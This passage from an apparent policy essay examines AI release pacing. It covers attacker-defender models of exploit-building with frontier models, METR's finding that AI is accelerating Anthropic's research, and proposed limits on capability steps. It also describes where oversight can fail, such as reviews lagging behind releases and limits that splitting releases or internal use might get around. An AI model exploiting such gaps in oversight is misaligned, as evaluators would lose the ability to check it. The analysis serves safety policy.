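| Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 31% | 37% |

Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index but, by these estimates, was only slightly better at building exploits. Mythos Preview was almost twice as good as Opus 4.6 at building them, a jump that no one could have predicted from a general index.

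A calculation for one flaw shows why a head start helps. The average wait for each step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success, and shipping a tested patch takes one week.

| Who has which model | Attacker ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

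If both sides get the better model, the defender speeds up, but the attacker speeds up more. The defender finishes first only if its model is better than the attacker's. Even then, users take up to nine more weeks to install the patch.

The full game gives similar results. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, while the defender's total losses hardly change. With two flaws to fix, the developer does best to give the defender a 24-week head start with Mythos Preview, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release would. With one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. A head start helps more when the step is larger. In the one-flaw version, it prevents 23% of attacks for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and 14% for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

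In 2025, Narayanan said he would be more willing to consider slowing AI down if cyberattackers gained an advantage over defenders as models improved. In the game, better models lead to more attacks, but that result comes from estimated abilities and an assumed race, not from records of real attacks.

The recommended head start is also uncertain. The researchers had no data on what a delay costs a developer, so they chose a value. They also assumed the developer had no competitors, although the lead on Epoch AI's index typically lasts only about seven weeks. If a rival sold an equally capable model to everyone in the eighth week, a planned 24-week head start would end early. Competition may shorten the time defenders have while keeping public capability steps small.

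Fable 5 may be a compromise between this game-theoretic model and the AI Futures argument. Anthropic gave the public most of Mythos's general ability but blocked security work, so outsiders could study the model while Anthropic's partners kept their advantage in finding flaws. This works only if users can't get around the block. The compromise also doesn't settle how Anthropic should use Mythos for its own research, because the game includes only defenders and attackers outside the company.

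### Whether there is time to learn from each model

Faster progress makes it harder to learn from each model before the next one arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

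METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

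When progress speeds up, each release on a fixed schedule brings a larger gain in capability. Suppose a developer's models used to improve by 2 points every 60 days, and its staff need three weeks to study each one.

| Rate of progress | Step after 60 days | Interval that keeps the step at 2 points | Share of that interval taken by a three-week study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | 2 points | 60 days | 35% |
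| 1.3 times | 2.6 points | 46 days | 46% |
| Twice | 4 points | 30 days | 70% |
| Three times | 6 points | 20 days | 105% |

When progress doubles in speed, the developer can keep its steps small by releasing more often, but it then has less time to study each model. It has 15 days for every point of progress instead of 30, however it divides that progress into releases.

Outside reviews already take longer than some release intervals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November. Between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A late review can still be useful if its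 findings apply to the next model, but those findings become less reliable as small capability steps add up.

AI might also speed up safety research. OpenAI has used AI-written critiques to help people notice models' mistakes, and o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment. If safety work also went twice as fast, staff could learn as much in 15 days as they once did in 30. But OpenAI acknowledges in *How we think about safety and alignment* that safety is harder to measure than abilities such as solving math problems, and therefore harder to improve by training. METR's evidence of acceleration is strongest for tasks that are easy to measure.

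The available time may shrink further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

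### What a limit would have to measure

Limiting the number of public releases would make the capability steps between them larger, and a developer could still use any number of stronger models internally.

A minimum time between models has a similar weakness, because it makes the capability step smaller only if the developer also stops or slows work on improving the next model.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests that the most advanced developers may need to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Such a limit would slow some progress, but not progress that comes from better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

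In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure closer to capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He recommends that developers compare their models' *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI published some of its own figures even though they could help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator from METR who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power because it also captures gains in efficiency.

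However, perplexity mainly reflects pretraining. The Decoder reports that o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base model. If so, all three models have the same base perplexity, yet o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Pachocki argues that later training mostly harnesses intelligence the base model already has. For safety, a sudden improvement in harnessing that intelligence can matter as much as a better base model.

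A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI wants the limits to evolve, so their effect would depend on who could raise them and on what evidence.

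A limit on the size of a capability step might bar a developer from using a model for AI research if it scored more than 3 points above the last model that outside evaluators had fully studied. At 12 points of progress a year, the developer would reach the limit after three months, and at 24 points a year after six weeks. If the evaluators had not finished by then, the developer would have to wait. Splitting the progress into smaller releases would not get around the limit, as with Google's fixed point of comparison.

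The limit would also need separate thresholds for dangerous abilities, since a jump like the one Mythos made in hacking may not show up in a general score. OpenAI has such a threshold for cybersecurity. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Developers would have to test models during training to apply such thresholds before internal use. Outsiders would need access to unreleased models to check the results, and permission to publish enough evidence for others to judge whether the developer had kept to the limit.
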